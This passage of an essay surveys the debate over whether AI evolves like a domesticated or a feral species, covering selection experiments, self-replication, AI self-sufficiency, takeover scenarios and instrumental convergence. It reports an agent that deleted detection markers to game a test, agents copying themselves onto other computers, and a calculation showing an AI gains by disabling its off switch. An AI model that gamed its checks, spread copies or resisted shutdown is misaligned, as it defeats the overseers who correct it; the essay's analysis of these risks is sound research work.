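The PNAS paper criticised Boudry and Friederich for assuming centralised control over copying. When a company releases a model for anyone to download, users, hobbyists and competitors can modify and copy it. Some may select for attention-grabbing output or the ability to get past filters, even if the company selected for obedience. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming.

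Boudry replied in several essays, including *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and in a letter that PNAS published in July. In the longest version of his argument, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he says that having many breeders is normal, since thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan. He adds that AI systems are less likely to evolve towards a single dangerous type if their breeders want different things. In his view, someone who breeds AI for cyberattacks may do great harm, but the harm comes from that person's intentions and not from blind selection.

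This is a good answer to the claim that AI is already evolving without human direction. It is less reassuring about the future, because thousands of breeders can't easily enforce a common rule. Even if most keep their systems under control, one careless or malicious person could release a system that copies itself.

### Selecting for intelligence

People have bred farm animals for traits such as milk yield and coat colour, which have little effect on how easily people can control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this may gradually remove the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that programmers have been making chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas a system that can write code and operate other computers could use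 its ability to get around restrictions if it had some reason to.

Geneticists have a standard way to describe how selection on one trait affects another. If trait 1 is cognitive ability and trait 2 is controllability, the change in average controllability in one generation is

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂,

where β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly developers select for each trait, G₂₂ is the amount of inherited variation in controllability, and G₁₂ measures how far inherited differences in the two traits go together. If G₁₂ is zero, as in Boudry's chess example, selecting for ability leaves controllability unchanged. If G₁₂ is −0.5, G₂₂ is 1 and β₁ is 1, controllability falls unless β₂ is at least 0.5. So even if the two traits conflict, developers can prevent a decline by selecting strongly enough for controllability. Neither side in the exchange estimates G₁₂.

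An experiment with language models shows how selection on one trait can damage another. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 AI agents for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions on how to behave. Each agent earned money for submitting answers. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt.

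In one market, agents paid a fine for each wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, agents paid nothing for wrong answers but paid for every token (a small piece of text) they produced. Their responses became much shorter, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. By the end, some of their prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

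Accuracy fell because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market worked, so they could not have planned to exploit it. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random for comparison, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the change was not statistically significant. The random rewording of prompts is therefore a poor explanation for the collapse.

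The experiment is breeding, since the researchers set the payment rules and their program did the copying. It shows that breeders can ruin a trait they care about if they forget to reward it. A business that checked its agents' answers would notice a 90% error rate, but some kinds of work are harder to check.

### What counts as deception

The PNAS paper says AI systems already show "deceptive competence", which makes it harder for developers to tell which ones are safe. Boudry doubts that this is deception in the biological sense. In *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the July exchange, he defines biological deception as sending false information to benefit one's own survival or reproduction. A moth doesn't know that its wing pattern misleads birds, but the genes for the pattern spread because birds are misled. He thinks a language model gains nothing comparable, and produces deceptive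 text because it learned to continue human writing, some of which is deceptive.

Boudry says an evolutionary explanation of deception requires evidence that deceptive systems outcompete honest ones over many generations. He says AI companies currently retrain models that show signs of deception, which selects against deception. But this works only for deception that the companies detect. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of AI models whose beliefs can score well on a test without having good effects. In the simulation, repeated testing could make deceptive beliefs universal. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions and doesn't show how often this happens in real AI development.

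Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that the origin of deception matters less than its effects. A system that can mislead people may gain influence over them, whether that ability came from evolution or training. It might then use that influence to become able to copy itself with inherited variation. Their argument requires the system to use deception persistently for some purpose, and Boudry denies that language models have such purposes.

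According to the reply, developers can test only how a complex AI system behaves, which may not reveal rare failures. A system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests, but it would fail about 100 times in ten million uses. Boudry responds that breeders have nearly always judged animals by their appearance and behaviour, without knowing their genes. That is true, but a breeder's mistake usually affects a few animals at first, whereas a company can give millions of people the same faulty AI system at once.

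### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry thinks someone will probably release self-copying AI eventually, by accident or on purpose, and that it would be hard to eradicate. But he doesn't expect it to end civilisation. Computer viruses are the closest precedent, and some alter their own code to avoid detection. Attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades, yet no virus has caused a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects security experts to use obedient AI systems against feral ones.

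Computer viruses show that defenders can contain self-copying software, but they are weaker evidence about software that evolves. People write most new viruses, and as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, most have no source of mutations. A feral AI system that could invent new methods of attack might adapt faster than viruses do.

Boudry also argues that parasites rarely eliminate their hosts and predators rarely eliminate their prey. The exceptions are relevant to AI because they often involve new arrivals, such as the brown tree snake on Guam. Boudry acknowledges another exception, the large animals that humans eliminated in the last ice age, but replies that those animals were much less intelligent than humans, while feral AI would face competition from domesticated AI. His prediction therefore depends on domesticated AI being capable enough to defend against feral AI and remaining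 under control.

A commenter on his essay sees a further reason for hope in feral dogs, which keep many traits that people bred into their ancestors and are friendlier to people than wolves are. Feral AI systems might similarly keep some of the traits they were trained to have. If cooperating with people stopped helping them spread, though, they could lose those traits faster than dogs would, because software generations can be much shorter.

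### How much precaution is justified

Müller and colleagues want AI regulated immediately because some experts think it could cause society to collapse. They appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

Boudry objects that precaution can do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He also thinks opposition to nuclear power led to deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts that the threat of an irreversible catastrophe could justify stronger precautions, but doubts that computing experts alone can judge whether AI will develop drives of its own.

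His objection applies more to some measures than to others. The Rio principle covers only cost-effective measures, and a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents would give up much less than a general halt to AI development. Boudry supports such a ban, so he agrees with Müller and colleagues on one important rule. They disagree mainly about how soon people will need it.

They also disagree about the paper's warning of a coming "Wuhan moment". Boudry took this as a claim that AI systems resemble the virus that causes COVID-19, and replied that the virus's ancestors had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while people have always bred AI. Müller and colleagues say they meant that the ways a pandemic could start were known beforehand, and that stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the ways, and thinks it will be equally hard to predict which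 feral AI systems might cause trouble.

### Measuring the approach to feral AI

A regulator who wants to prevent an ecosystem scenario needs to know when a system is close to one. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without help
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
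- whether the system can produce variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- whether some variants do better than others because of rewards, popularity, profit or success at avoiding removal
- what access the system has to the outside world, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots

The first four properties together roughly amount to Lewontin's conditions, with the system controlling its own reproduction. Rana and Singh would also require developers to record the ancestry of important AI agents, including changes to their prompts, memories and tools. They also propose firm limits, such as a ban on acquiring cloud computing without human approval. Regulators could check these limits more easily than a general instruction to keep AI domesticated. But most are yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh don't say in their letter how much of each property would make a system dangerous.

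### Who selects and who copies in real systems

The clearest digital example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. Ray began with an 80-instruction program that could copy itself, introduced random errors and let the copies compete for memory and processing time. When memory filled up, the simulation removed programs, starting mostly with the oldest. Ray set no goal beyond this competition. Shorter, parasitic programs soon evolved that lacked their own copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. Programs that resisted the parasites followed, and then programs that exploited them.

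Tierra supports the claim that blind selection can produce selfish behaviour in software without any intelligence. But Ray had designed its programming language so that random changes would often leave a working program, whereas a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it. The programs also ran on a simulated computer, so they could not spread to real ones.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes how the system keeps an archive of AI agents that write software. The system picks an agent from the archive, and that agent modifies its own code to produce a new version, which then takes coding tests. The PNAS paper cites the system as a step towards an ecosystem scenario because the agents improve the same coding skills they use to modify themselves. Boudry answers that people chose the tests, which largely determine which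 agents produce offspring. The system also can't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims. Selection under human control can therefore favour a system that defeats the test, as the PNAS paper warns, although the researchers noticed in this case.

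People share AI models on the website Hugging Face and adapt one another's work. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied about 1.86 million models there and traced which ones were adapted from others. Models in the same family resembled each other, as heredity would imply. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent. In organisms that inherit everything from one parent and mutate at random, a parent and its offspring should be more alike than two siblings. The result suggests that many developers were changing models quickly and in similar directions.

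| System | Who sets the criterion | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Nobody directly; programs compete for memory and processing time | The programs, inside a simulated computer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers, through coding tests | A procedure that the researchers wrote |
| Models on Hugging Face | Many developers and users, with different aims | The people who adapt and upload models |
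| Simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues | The researchers, through payment rules | The researchers' program |

Tierra is the only example in which the individuals control their own copying. Hugging Face has the many selectors that the PNAS paper describes, but people there still decide which models to adapt. It is therefore closer to Boudry's description of many breeders than to an ecosystem.

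### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and placed copies there. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but it removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario. The copies would still have to keep running, differ in ways they passed on, and spread at different rates because of those differences.

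In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, but an agent that breaks into a computer without leaving a copy of itself has not reproduced. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, written by a biologist, points out that self-improvement isn't reproduction either. It argues that computers can't become humans' successors unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and continually get better at replicating.

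Some theorists think natural selection doesn't require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve because some members interact with their environment in ways that help them last longer. On this view, natural selection could act on long-running AI agents that people find hard to remove, even if they never made copies. But without copying, successful agents wouldn't multiply, so the process would be much less like the spread of a pest or virus.

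### When AI does the breeder's work

A breeder proposes variations, tests the results, decides which to keep and arranges for them to reproduce. AI systems now do some of this work. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine write their own modifications, while people control the other steps. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The designers chose that measure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

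*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three processes that AI systems can combine. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on variants that already exist. In Lamarckian evolution, later systems inherit improvements that earlier ones learned, as if a blacksmith's children were born with strong arms. In agent-directed evolution, the AI system chooses where to concentrate the search for improvements. As AI directs more of its own evolution, the process becomes less like natural selection, but people also have less say in where it leads.

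AI companies already delegate part of their research to AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

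AI remains domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition as long as people decide which systems to train, copy and release. A farmer who uses a machine to sort seeds still controls the breeding and can inspect the seeds. But people who rely on AI systems to propose a new model, test it and report the results may base their approval on information they can't check. They would still formally control copying, but the AI systems would have most of the influence over which models got copied.

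Boudry and Friederich's reassuring argument depends on the breeder being human and having foresight. If AI systems led AI development, the process could keep the foresight but lose the human control, so it would be neither human breeding nor blind evolution. The selfishness that selection produces in wild animals would then be a poor guide to the result. The history of dogs would be a poor guide too, because people bred dogs for traits that people wanted.

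## Where AI differs from a rival species

The capability argument compares people with gorillas, but people build AI, supply its electricity and repair its hardware, and gorillas never did anything equivalent for humans. Other differences favour AI, such as how quickly a computer can copy software.

### How much human labour AI still needs

Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposes judging AI's independence from people by whether a population of AI systems could survive and keep growing without them. The systems would have to run power stations, repair their robots, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. In January 2026, Cotra thought this was plausibly five to ten years away.

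In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, sees less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use because of their software, so better AI could quickly make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has a fine sense of touch and heals when cut, and a person can work for decades, while a robot may need repairs after a few days. He also expects firms to keep pairing specialised machines with people, because a machine that does 99% of a job, with a person to do the rest,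 will often cost less than a humanoid robot that does everything.

Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

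Robots already do some of the work of assembling AI servers. In October 2026 the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer Hon Hai, also known as Foxconn, said that robots had improved key steps in the process, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026). ServerNews' *Machines That Make Machines* gives the results. Robots fitted a metal bar that carries power, fastening it at 16 points. They succeeded more than 95% of the time and took 160 seconds, against targets of 99.5% and 124 seconds. When plugging in connectors, they succeeded 90% to 95% of the time and took 40 seconds per cable, against a target of 72 seconds for all four cables. Nvidia said the technology was not ready for mass use.

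The difference between 95% and 99.5% matters because errors accumulate. If a server needed 20 such steps, robots with a 95% success rate would complete all of them only 36% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at a 99.5% success rate.

United Daily News' *Nvidia Shares Latest Automation Results with Hon Hai* reports that a fully automated line assembled Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. It does not explain which tasks "fully automated" covers, so people may still supply the parts and repair the machines. NVIDIA's *Foxconn develops physical AI enabled smart factories with digital twins* reports that robots will work alongside employees at a server plant in Houston.

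Data centres are at a similar stage. Meta has been testing two-armed robots on cables in Iowa, under human supervision, and a robot that reseats server components in Ohio, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. One employee feared that robots would replace 80% of the technicians, but a Meta spokesman said the company needed more workers. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) describes machines that help build solar power for Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana. But Hyperion should still create 7,500 jobs during construction and 1,000 permanent ones, according to ACS's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*.

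These examples come from the end of a long chain that begins in mines and includes chip factories, shipping and power grids. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how that number changes.

### Protection or delay

An AI system that killed everyone today would soon stop working. AI Impacts points out that the specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and that people make the replacements and maintain the power grid. An AI system with long-term plans would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until it could make chips and maintain the grid itself. It would also need to test these abilities, and people would notice it practising chip manufacture more easily than they would notice it deceiving them.

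A commenter on the post objects that it overlooks partial solutions. An AI system might, for example, keep only a few of its chips running. If chips failed at random after six years on average, half would fail within about four years, but 1% would still work after 28. The surviving chips would still need electricity, and power grids need constant repair.

Commercial automation weakens the warning that AI Impacts hopes for. Hon Hai trains robots to build servers and Meta trains robots to maintain them, and both companies test these skills openly for ordinary business reasons. If an AI system later tried to become independent, companies might have already tested most of the skills it needed.

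AI may also need far fewer people than now exist. Fifty million workers would be about 0.6% of humanity, though they depend on farmers, doctors and many others. Lee thinks AI could run a society through workers who wore cameras and took instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would refuse. He also doubts that a few thousand would be enough, because the work is spread around the world and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. Cotra is most concerned about the point when AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, because it might find that many volunteers or coerce that many people.

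Richards and colleagues consider whether AI could manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons for it. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing software to counter it, as companies already do for fraudulent emails. These measures would help against the scams that people run with AI today, but it is less clear whether they would work against a system much better at persuasion than any human.

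An AI system with long-term goals is unlikely to deliberately cause human extinction soon because it depends on human work, but this protection shrinks as robots take over more of that work.

### What human origin changes

People decide how to train AI systems, test them before release and can withdraw them. Gorillas could not test early humans or allow only the friendly ones to reproduce. This difference makes the outlook for people considerably better, provided that tests reveal dangerous systems and someone acts on the results.

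People would not be safe from an AI system that escaped their control just because they had built it. Paul Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) gives transmissible cancer as a biological example of a lineage that escaped the organism that produced it. The cancer begins with one animal's own cells, which then spread to other animals and evolve independently. Tasmanian devils spread one such cancer by biting each other, and their numbers have fallen steeply since it appeared in the 1990s. A similar cancer has infected dogs for thousands of years without threatening them as a species.

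Developers can plan ahead, unlike an immune system, so they have a better chance of preventing an AI from escaping their control. But AI's human origin doesn't guarantee that it will be harmless, since a contagious tumour that harms Tasmanian devils descends from the cells of a devil.

### Copies and small populations

AI systems do not need mates or suffer from inbreeding, so they would not face some of the risks that small Neanderthal groups did. A single surviving copy could in principle replace all the others.

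Suppose that people have a 90% chance of finding and deleting each copy of an AI system. If there are 100 copies and each outcome is independent, the chance of deleting them all is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 38,000. But identical copies share the same weaknesses, so one method might work against all of them. In the 1840s a single disease destroyed much of Ireland's potato crop, partly because most farmers grew genetically identical plants of one variety.

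AI systems can also share improvements. Every child has to learn to read, whereas a company can train one model and copy the result to all its computers. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that this makes AI dangerous even if it is no more capable than people, because the copies could outnumber humans, control more resources and coordinate against them. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs one chip to run, the same chips can run 100,000 copies as soon as training ends.

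Copying therefore makes AI harder to eliminate than a small group of animals, and means it could overpower people with a smaller advantage in intelligence. AI still depends on people for the chips and electricity that each running copy needs. The number of copies can grow quickly only until the hardware runs out.

### What people and AI both need

Competitive exclusion requires a large niche overlap, and AI and people need few of the same things to survive. AI systems do not need food, medicine or breathable air. But AI and people both use electricity and land, and AI increasingly does work that people are paid to do.

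A planned data centre in Queensland, with Anthropic as its main tenant, will require new generating capacity equal to a quarter of the state's power, according to ACS. If its owners add that much, other users need not lose any electricity. Data centres have not yet made land scarce either. The Hyperion data centre covers nine square kilometres, and it would take more than 160,000 sites of that size to cover 1% of the world's land.

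Rapid growth could bring AI into competition with people for resources. If AI used 1% of a region's electricity and its use doubled every two years, it would need the region's whole present supply in just over 13 years. People could build more power stations or limit AI's share, as long as they were still in charge of such decisions. An AI system that made those decisions might use land that people needed to grow food.

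Competition for paid work has no close equivalent among animals. An AI system doesn't eat, but a person who loses a job to one may be unable to afford food. Whether this happens depends on who owns the AI, what new jobs appear and how governments share the income. A bird gains nothing when a rival eats its seeds, but people could in principle become much richer from machines that do their work.

### The example of ants

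Humans don't trade with ants, and people often cite this to dispute the idea that a superintelligent AI would trade with humans instead of harming them. Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks they have the reason wrong. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks or leaving people's houses, but humans don't trade with them for it because neither side can tell the other what it wants.

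Grace estimates what trade with ants might be worth. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so she guesses that people could hire them for $5. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, the colony could remove about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. People can't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply to them.

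Economists have a more general argument for trade between unequal partners, called comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can make 100 parts or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one part or do ten repairs. The AI is better at both. But in the time each needs for one repair, the AI could make a whole part, while the person could make only a tenth of one. If the person does ten repairs for five parts, the AI spends three minutes making the parts instead of six minutes doing the repairs. The person gets five parts instead of the one they could have made in that hour.

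Both sides gain from this exchange, but the person may still not earn enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about three million by 1960, because feeding them cost more than their work was worth. Similarly, the land and energy that keep a person alive might support machines that do more. Copying makes this worse, because an AI system that is short of time can run another copy of itself instead of hiring someone, if it has the hardware.

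Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. But she doesn't expect this as soon as AI becomes powerful, and thinks people might keep some specialised jobs for a while. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way in return for being left alone.

A powerful party may also take what it wants without trading for it. Grace points out that people can't take most of the ants' potential services by force. But this is partly because nobody can threaten an ant. People understand threats, and slave owners have used them to force others to work. The ability to communicate therefore makes both trade and coercion possible. Trade would protect people only if AI systems had some reason to keep agreements, such as institutions strong enough to punish theft or values that favoured people.

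### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Competition and trade require two separate parties. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that humans and AI might instead become a single unit of natural selection. This would be a major evolutionary transition, like the one in which two microbes combined to form the complex cell.

Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and requires parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. The pairs of person and device would vary, children would inherit their parents' genes and AI, and some pairs would have more children than others. The pairs would therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Over time, selection could make people and their AI increasingly dependent on each other, until they stayed together without the law.

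Rainey's team used bacteria to show how selection can act on pairs. They filled 60 small wells with mixtures of red and green bacteria, which looked yellow when the two were equally common. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but both colours persisted when they kept the yellowest communities.

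The experiment's 35 generations took about 70 days, but 35 human generations would take about 1,000 years. Families would also need to pass on different AI systems, but today millions of people use the same few models, which companies frequently replace. A law could start the process soon, but natural selection would be far too slow to shape the outcome over the next few decades.

Companies might change faster. In his 2026 paper, Rainey suggests a business could store its routines and knowledge in an AI system and copy that system to new sites, which would recruit their own staff. The new businesses would resemble the old one, and competition would favour those that spread most reliably. He expects such businesses to select workers who comply with the AI's decisions.

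Rainey and his colleague Michael Hochberg also developed the idea in a 2025 paper, suggesting that humans might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information. Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). He notes that past transitions often made the parts less autonomous but produced more stable wholes.

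Rainey's later paper is less comforting. Of the two microbes that merged to form the complex cell, one led to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. Mitochondria have been extremely successful in abundance and persistence, but they no longer control their own reproduction. Merger therefore makes extinction less likely but doesn't prevent a loss of control.

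### Which past cases to count

AI could belong to several reference classes, or sets of past cases, and they suggest different outcomes.

| Past cases | What usually happened | Main difference from AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans and related hominins | The others disappeared as separate populations, though some left descendants | They were close relatives with similar bodies and needs |
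| Humans and large animals | Many species died out, while others, such as gorillas, survive at humans' mercy | The animals did not create humans and could not negotiate |
| Introduced and native species | Most newcomers eliminated nothing, but a few predators eliminated many species | The worst newcomers ate animals that had no defences |
| Domesticated species and humans | Humans stayed in control and the domesticated species multiplied | Humans never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves |

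Outcomes also vary within each class. Grey squirrels introduced from North America have replaced red squirrels in much of Britain, but red squirrels are still common elsewhere in Europe. There are now more than a billion cattle, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

A forecaster can combine the classes by giving each a weight. If class i has weight wᵢ and suggests a probability pᵢ that people will lose control, the forecast is

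P = Σ wᵢ pᵢ.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities for the four classes in the table are 80%, 60%, 5% and 1%, in that order. With equal weights, P is about 37%. If domesticated species get 70% of the weight and each of the other classes gets 10%, P falls to about 15%. If large animals get the 70% instead, P rises to about 51%. Evolutionary history can help estimate the probabilities, but the weights depend on how closely AI resembles each class, which is mainly a question about technology.

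It is also uncertain whether humans or AI would be the domesticator. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to a domesticated animal, whereas Butler expected machines to domesticate people. Past cases of domestication therefore suggest either that people will stay in control or that they will live comfortably under the control of machines.

A forecaster could also choose a much wider class, such as all pairs of species that live in the same region. Extinction would then seem very unlikely, because most of these pairs coexist. Humans, for example, ignore most plankton. But most of the pairs have little effect on each other, and people worry about AI because they expect it to have a large effect.

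Looking only at cases with a large difference in intelligence seems more relevant, but humans are the more intelligent side in nearly all of them. This greatly reduces the amount of independent evidence. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n independent trials as

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

If humans had displaced 100 species and each case were independent, Laplace's rule of succession would give about a 99% chance of displacement in the next case. If all 100 counted as one trial, because the same species was responsible each time, the chance would be only 67%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a separate case. Neither figure is a sensible forecast for AI, since humans have also left many species alive. Also, none of these cases involves a species that deliberately built a more intelligent one.

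### A danger that does not depend on evolution

People can reject every comparison between AI and species and still think AI is dangerous. One reason to think so is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same means. These include Hinton's two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and also preventing others from changing the system's goals.

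Suppose an AI system has a year-long task and a 90% chance of completing it if nobody intervenes. If there is a 20% chance that its owners will switch it off first, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is to cure a disease or sell shoes, and it does not require the system to have ancestors, offspring or rivals.

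The main objection to the comparison is that AI systems may not have goals that lead them to seek resources or keep themselves running. AI Impacts notes that a system without long-term goals has less reason to acquire as many resources as possible. A program that answers a question and stops gains little from running tomorrow. Companies have commercial reasons to build agents that work on long projects, but an agent that spends months on a project can still let its owners cancel the project if its goal includes having their permission.

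An AI system with a reason to seek power may still lack a sufficient reason to attack people. Greater ability could make it easier for the system to overpower humans, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with them. Its choice would depend on its goals and the downsides of each option. While AI depends on human workers, attacking them could lead to its own destruction, so the long-term goals that give a system a reason to seek power also give it a reason to wait.

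These objections concern how engineers design and train AI systems, so better evidence about Neanderthals or island birds would not settle them. Even if the comparison with a rival species fails completely, that would remove only one argument for expecting AI to harm people, and the risk from instrumental convergence would not change.
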